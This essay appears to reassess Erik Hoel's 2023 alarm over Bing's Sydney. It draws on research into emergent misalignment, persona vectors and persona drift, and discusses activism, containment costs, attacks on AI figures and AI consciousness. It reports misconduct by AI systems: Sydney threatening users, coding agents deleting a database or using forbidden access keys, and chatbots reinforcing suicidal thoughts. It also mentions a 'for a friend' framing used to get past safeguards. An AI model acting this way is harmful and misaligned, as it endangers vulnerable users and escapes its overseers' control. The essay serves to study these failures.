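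Outsiders would need the training data and the model to settle this, and people still arguing about Sydney in 2026 had neither. Microsoft's first-week explanation (long sessions and users' tone) is compatible with Gwern's, but it accounts better for when Bing Chat misbehaved than for why ChatGPT did not.

If Gwern is right, Microsoft's limit of five turns was a sensible partial fix, because errors had less time to build up. The limit would not prevent a hostile reply on the first turn after a search, which seems to be what happened to Marvin von Hagen. It also didn't change the model, so Microsoft needed to train the model better before it could safely raise the limit to thirty.

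### What later experiments found

Hoel's claim that models contain unwanted characters has held up fairly well. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the researchers presented as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that a model learns what kind of character would secretly write such code, and then plays that character everywhere.

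In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each version eight open-ended questions thirty times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
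| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also lost points after training on secure code, so fine-tuning itself probably caused part of their decline. Training on insecure code caused a far larger drop in every case, but it did not make the models detectably worse at a general knowledge test. A model can therefore become much nastier without becoming less able.

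It may become less steady, though. Costa and Vicente also had the models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different characters, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme answer 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent, and all four models contradicted themselves more often. Training on secure code had milder versions of both effects. Hoel had said that Sydney lacked the coherence to be a global threat, and these results suggest that a model can lose coherence as it becomes hostile. That may make it less able to carry out a long-term plot, but it wouldn't rule out a single rash action.

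In these experiments, researchers also had to train a model on harmful examples, which as far as anyone knows Microsoft did not do. Other researchers have looked for unwanted characters inside models directly. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, can be used to find a trait in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a researcher can extract a vector *v* for a trait such as "evil" from only a plain-language description. Replacing an activation *h* with *h* + α*v* then strengthens the trait in the model's behavior when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative. Developers can also monitor the trait without changing the model.

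A model can be "evil" without behaving like Sydney. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts a model's evil answers into four types taken from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. One of them, threatened egotism, means attacking people who challenge you. It describes Sydney very well, but it was rare among the evil answers studied. The paper also finds that persona vectors change most in early training, long before anyone fine-tunes the model into an assistant.

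The closest match to what happened in February 2023 comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, play 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and prophets. They averaged the activations for each role and found that, in all three models, the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual helpful assistant. They could use this to measure how far a model had drifted from its normal character at any point in a conversation.

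The models stayed close to their assistant persona when handling coding and practical questions. They drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings, much as Kevin Roose had pressed Sydney. The models often became mystical and theatrical when Lu and colleagues deliberately pushed them further from the persona. In one test, a Llama model talking to a simulated user in distress drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within the normal range prevented this.

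This supports Gwern's claim that a conversation can carry a model away from its intended character, but it also weakens his theory, because these models had already been trained to be helpful and harmless. The lack of RLHF may have made Sydney worse, but models can drift even with it. Five turns may also have been about the right limit, since *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a Llama model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

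Gwern's prediction that Sydney would survive in training data has come true in a limited sense. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) collected 4,536 fables from 12 models. The models wrote some with no system prompt, some with Bing Chat's original prompt, and some with only the words "You are Sydney". With those three words, newer models could imitate a character they knew only from their training data. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reproduced Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases. But these models had been prompted to imitate Sydney, and they did so only in fables. Gwern reported in 2024 that people had seen manipulative, Sydney-like characters appear unprompted in Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot. Those reports are anecdotal, but they are closer to what he had predicted.

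### Harm without hostility

Almost all of this evidence is still about what models write. Wentworth's standard was output that causes harm, and by 2026 some cases met it, or would if the allegations are true. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a family's legal complaint about ChatGPT. Their attorney alleges the chatbot "leaned into" a user's thoughts of self-harm when it should have interrupted them. According to a criticism quoted there, OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume the best of users and not to ask what they intended. In a separate study, researchers got past a chatbot's safeguards by saying a request was for a friend or a school presentation.

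If the attorney is right, this case is nearly the same as Wentworth's example of real misalignment. ChatGPT's alleged fault, being too agreeable, is also the opposite of Sydney's behaviour. In 2023, one reader of Hubinger's post wondered whether companies made their chatbots so flattering to stop them from behaving like Bing Chat. If so, the effort to prevent Sydney's behaviour may have contributed to a more dangerous fault.

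Other harm comes from agents, which are models that can use software and act on a user's behalf. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the company's entire production database in nine seconds. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder version of the problem, in which agents on difficult tasks sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed. The author had seen this only occasionally and expected fewer such problems in ordinary programming work.

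Hoel was therefore right that more capable systems would do harm their makers had not intended, but wrong to expect it to come from a malicious character like Sydney. An agent can destroy a company's data while trying to finish its work. Threats like Sydney's are also easier to catch. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that a second model could check an AI's plans for threats, and Microsoft's filter did delete some of Sydney's, though not immediately. Such a filter would be of little use against an agent that does harm without making threats.

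## Whether panic and containment were the right answer

Hoel wanted a frightened public to force governments and companies to slow AI development. He also thought they could confine advanced AI to a few regulated developers because it cost so much to build. His claim about cost is easier to check than the idea that public fear would slow development.

### Activism before plans

In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel complained that the AI safety movement had asked AI companies "very politely" to make sure humans survived. He thought this worked about as well as asking Exxon to stop drilling for oil. He had little more faith in technical work on aligning AI with human values, which he compared to wording a wish so carefully that a genie can't twist it. He wanted the movement to copy climate activists, whose method he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

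To defend acting without a plan, Hoel imagined someone in 1970 who was convinced that climate change was dangerous. This person could have found plenty of good reasons why countries would never cooperate, and nobody had a foolproof solution. Hoel thought the person should have become an activist anyway. He applied this even to tactics he disliked. He hated it when climate protesters threw soup at a van Gogh behind glass, but he decided that political will fades if nobody goes to extremes. He suggested that AI protesters throw soup over OpenAI's doors or Microsoft's lobby and then glue themselves to the floor.

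Hoel's own response was milder. According to The Intrinsic Perspective, he signed a Change.org petition to unplug Bing Chat that had appeared the day before his essay came out. He conceded that the petition might be overblown or tongue-in-cheek, given how little Sydney could do. Its argument was that if Microsoft left this AI on, "it seems increasingly unlikely that any AI will ever be turned off". That doesn't really follow. A company can keep a rude chatbot online and still switch off a system that is causing serious damage, because it has a much stronger reason to do so. Microsoft ended up shortening the conversations and keeping the chatbot.

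Hoel also hoped to use anger about other things, such as the political opinions of chatbots. People were already arguing over these, and he wrote "That's great", since outrage might bring oversight. But angry people tend to get rules about whatever made them angry, and a law on political bias would not stop a company from releasing a system it hadn't tested properly. One of his readers had "activism fatigue syndrome" after years of "knitting, kneeling, souping", and thought the problem too serious for "society's tantrum-throwers".

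### False alarm or fire alarm

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working on safety at OpenAI, published the best case against panic on 22 February 2023. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, doesn't mention Hoel, but he answers people who had reached much the same conclusion. He worried that they were crying wolf. If experts call every sulky or confidently wrong reply a "dangerous alignment failure", the public will learn to roll its eyes, and it may then ignore a warning that matters. He wanted to reserve the phrase for cases where AI harms someone or helps a person do harm. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody. (That may no longer be true, if the families now suing OpenAI over suicides are right.)

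The public did lose interest for a while. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalled the warnings of a few years earlier and said people had since moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. That fits Aaronson's prediction, though people may just have got used to a useful tool. But by September, Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, described anxiety about an AI doomsday as "reaching a fever pitch".

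Aaronson's second objection was that a ban would have to be enforced, either by governments policing language models as they police drugs or by society through firings, boycotts and shame. This is a strong objection to banning something that anyone can make at home. Hoel wanted to restrict a handful of companies, so the objection is weaker against his proposal as long as only a handful of companies can build such systems.

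Aaronson's third objection is stronger. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s fought nuclear power and felt certain they were saving the world. In Aaronson's view, they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel, which helped cause the climate crisis. He probably blames the activists too much, since high interest rates and badly run construction also made reactors expensive. But the activists did roughly what Hoel recommends to his imaginary activist of 1970. They panicked first and left the details for later, including what would replace the reactors. Hoel's advice that "you don't need a plan" is safe only if slowing a technology down can't make things worse.

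Aaronson did not think the risk was zero. He said he might accept a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. A commenter replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AI doom below 30 per cent, in which case Aaronson ought to have joined the other side. Their disagreement was partly about the probability of catastrophe, which neither of them could measure.

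Aaronson also advised people to wait only "until we learn more". He imagined that an AI clever enough to be truly terrifying could also prove deep theorems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. A proof produced with AI settled that hypothesis in November 2026. This doesn't make the AI terrifying, because Aaronson didn't claim that every AI able to prove such theorems would be. But a defence of GPT based on how harmless and limited it was in early 2023 doesn't automatically apply to such systems.

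Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Aaronson that Sydney was mostly harmless but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He had feared that AI systems would seem fine until they were too powerful to stop. Sydney was frightening enough for ordinary people to notice, yet Microsoft could still have shut it down easily. He therefore wrote in his roundup that this could be the perfect time for "a fire alarm, a shot across the bow".

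He had doubts about this too, because companies might respond with precautions that hid the next warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. Microsoft's first response came close to doing that, since it limited the length of conversations and had the chatbot refuse to talk about itself. He also feared a bad precedent if companies saw that Microsoft had suffered little despite the public outcry. He hoped that investors would punish careless releases, but his own figures are discouraging. Microsoft's shares fell about 5 per cent between 14 and 17 February, from $272 to $258, and were still up 11 per cent for the month.

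On this evidence, Mowshowitz had the better view of Sydney. People can raise an alarm about a careless release without claiming that the chatbot is about to kill anyone, which answers most of Aaronson's worry about crying wolf. Hoel drew this distinction in his essay, but his call to imagine "the worst-case scenarios" and panic about them made it easy to miss.

### Battleships and alarm clocks

Hoel took his argument for containment from George Orwell's 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb". Orwell thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism, whereas only a few states could afford one as hard to build as a battleship. Hoel expected advanced AI to remain difficult and expensive to build. Only a few companies had succeeded with models that cost millions to train, and the administrative budget of DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had risen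 from £780 million to £1,254 million in 2021. He predicted in a footnote that costs would keep growing, partly because of regulation and legal risk.

The trouble is that "the cost of AI" can mean at least three things, and they have moved in different directions.

Training a frontier model is still extremely expensive. Hoel was right about this when he wrote in 2026 that companies had trained their models with "budgets bigger than anything seen before in our civilization". This helps regulators, because training requires large computing clusters, which a government can find and inspect more easily than it can find a model file. The former federal regulator who commented on his essay suggested putting automated risk controls on access to these clusters.

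Running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. Another reader, quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective, pointed out on the day of publication that nearly all the cost lay in training and that a copy could run on ordinary server hardware. The reader thought this did "not bode well for the nuclear bomb analogy". Hoel unwittingly raises the same objection in his essay. To show why a future "Sydney 5.0" would be dangerous if it escaped, he imagined it copying itself a million times, which is impossible with a battleship. If copying is as easy as he says, a single theft of the model could undo containment, although a million copies would still need a great deal of hardware.

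The third cost is that of reaching a fixed level of ability, and here Hoel's prediction did badly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On a PhD-level science test, a score of 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later:

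30 / 0.04 = 750.

At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would fall only about 47-fold (13^1.5) in eighteen months. The fall on the science test was therefore unusually large and is a poor basis for extrapolation. But even the average rate weakens Hoel's argument. If a battleship costs ten million times as much as an alarm clock, a price falling 13-fold a year would drop by that ratio in a little over six years.

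These are prices for using a model, not for training one. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor its customers and refuse some of them. It loses that control once somebody publishes the parameters of an equally good model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading models. In 2023, one of Hoel's readers worried that AI had "a worse China problem than climate change", because a single mistake by one country might be enough.

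Containment can work at the frontier, where it would restrict a few companies with enormous computing clusters, but any particular ability spreads beyond them fairly quickly. Whether that is enough depends on the danger. If the worst risk comes from systems far ahead of all the others, controlling the frontier is most of what is needed. If it comes from some fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, containment mainly gives people some months to prepare, far less than the eighty years for which nuclear weapons have stayed rare.

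### What activists did next

The first big campaign came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter got attention, which was Hoel's first goal, but the companies did not pause.

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the people trying to slow AI have only accelerated it. The obvious example is the founding of OpenAI, which Mowshowitz had cited in 2023. Elon Musk helped start the company because he feared what Google would do with AI, and so created another competitor. This is evidence against building AI out of fear of it, but Hoel was asking people to obstruct those building it, so the example is weak evidence against his approach.

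By 2026 some protests looked a lot like the ones Hoel had imagined. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August until they were hauled out. But not every protest at an AI company was about human extinction. *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a July display against OpenAI's work with the US Department of Defense, with a banner naming children killed when an American bomb hit a school in Iran. In December, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) found that AI safety advocates were still less willing to take drastic measures than their talk of an apocalypse would suggest, a complaint Hoel had made almost four years earlier.

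On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the threat to humanity. Hoel had used Altman's words in much the same way.

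Then, on 30 November, people with actual power made two proposals for limits. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported the proposal. In a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the same day for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

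This is closer to what Hoel wanted than anything that happened in 2023, but nothing connects it to his essay, and it is hard to say how much activism of any kind had to do with it. AI systems had given people new reasons to worry. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had read the arguments about extinction for years and found them intellectually convincing, but they didn't feel real until the swarm, a 2026 incident that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The post is titled *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. This one case supports Hoel's decision to write about an actual event, the Sydney episode, but it is also a reason not to expect people to panic just because a writer asks them to.

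### The violence of 2026

Hoel wrote in a footnote that bombings and assassinations are immoral and "also always backfire". On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly gone to threaten to burn the building down. The Next Web (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, among other crimes, and that he had written of his fear that AI would lead to human extinction. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports gunfire at the same house within three days of the first attack.

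eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that the suspect had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on a chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Hoel's essay had invited readers to join the "Butlerian Jihad". But the phrase comes from *Dune*, which has millions of readers, and there is no evidence that the suspect had ever heard of Hoel.

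The movement condemned the attack at once. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages on its server in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but the group had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). A moderator had warned him that advocating violence could get him removed. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI, a more confrontational group, also condemned the attack.

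The attacks went beyond Altman. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that someone fired thirteen bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. In September intruders wrecked two AI offices in Montreal and left a call to burn the data centres. Darth Sahara's *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that one of the offices belonged to the research institute Mila. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, had signed the pause letter.

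It would be unfair to blame all this on people who warn about extinction. The councillor's case was about a building project. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) put some of the blame on the industry, whose talk of AI as inevitable can make people desperate. But a writer who tells a large audience that their children may die, and that they should panic first and plan later, can't control what each reader does next. A footnote against violence is right, but readers can easily overlook it. A campaign with a definite demand at least gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

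### What chance of sentience should stop a company

Hoel's remaining argument was that Sydney might be able to feel. He asked whether anyone could be 95 per cent sure that it was not sentient, and what to do if the chance that it was sentient was 5 per cent, or 1 per cent: "What's your cutoff?" He imagined the model going through a thousand births and deaths a minute as chat windows opened and closed.

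At that rate there would be 1.44 million short lives a day. The same model runs every conversation, so presumably either all of them are sentient or none is. A 1 per cent chance of sentience therefore means a 99 per cent chance of no harm and a 1 per cent chance of harm on a vast scale, and only if closing a chat harms the chatbot at all. The expected number of sentient lives, 14,400 a day, is misleading because it averages these two outcomes. Hoel did not give a cutoff. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the petition he had signed, because if ending a chat kills Sydney, then unplugging Bing would presumably kill it too.

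Hoel has since dropped the question. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that any scientific theory that counts today's language models as conscious is either refuted or trivial. A theory of consciousness predicts what a system experiences from its internal workings, and researchers check the prediction against what the system says and does. But a language model could be replaced with something that gives exactly the same answers by other means, such as a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible input. If the theory then predicts a different experience, its prediction no longer matches the answers, and the theory is refuted. If it predicts the same experience whatever is inside, it only restates the system's behaviour, and Hoel calls it trivial.

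Hoel thinks this argument doesn't apply to people because they learn all the time, so a fixed table can't stand in for them. A deployed language model doesn't learn from a conversation and has to reread the whole text before each reply. In 2023 he suggested that Sydney had a kind of long-term memory because it could find its old conversations on the web, but by his later standard those conversations are only more text for it to read.

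In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel wrote that the paper "is not arguing about probabilities. LLMs are not conscious." That would make his earlier question about cutoffs pointless, at least for systems like Sydney.

jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that the proof works only if two major views of consciousness, illusionism and interactionist dualism, are false. Illusionism holds that experience as people usually conceive of it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism holds that a non-physical mind acts on the body. julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that nobody could build the lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, inputs of 100 pieces would need about 10^470 entries, and the observable universe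 has only around 10^80 atoms. Hoel can reply that the table only has to exist mathematically, but then it is odd to say that the table refutes a theory by experiment.

A simpler gap is that showing no testable theory could classify a language model as conscious doesn't show that it isn't conscious, because some facts may be impossible to test. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes roughly this position about AI in general in *AI and Consciousness*, where he maintains that neither the experts nor anyone else knows whether AI is conscious, and that "all is fog". If Schwitzgebel is right, Hoel was more justified in raising the question in 2023 than in answering it in 2025.

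Hoel also came to see a downside to encouraging speculation about sentient chatbots, which he had welcomed in 2023 as a source of outrage. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious* opens by describing acquaintances of his who "have lost their minds thanks to AI" and now send him messages about AI's supposed awakening.

Hoel's view of the main danger has shifted too, though less clearly. In mid-2026, after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, he suggested in *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, that the usual fear of superintelligence "may miss the true and more subtle danger", which is that conscious people will hand the running of civilisation to systems that experience nothing. He conceded in the same essay that language models might still be conscious under some "very strange" theory, and that readers might not find his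 argument completely sound.

Despite this apparent retreat from the alarm of 2023, Hoel was still alarmed a few months later, when he published "Humanity's Flight 93 Moment", which calls for a ban on smart machines making smarter ones. The title refers to the passengers who fought the hijackers of their plane on 11 September 2001. The ban is a more definite demand than panic. It also fits the change in costs, because a ban on AI that builds better AI would apply first to the companies at the frontier, where containment has the best chance of working.
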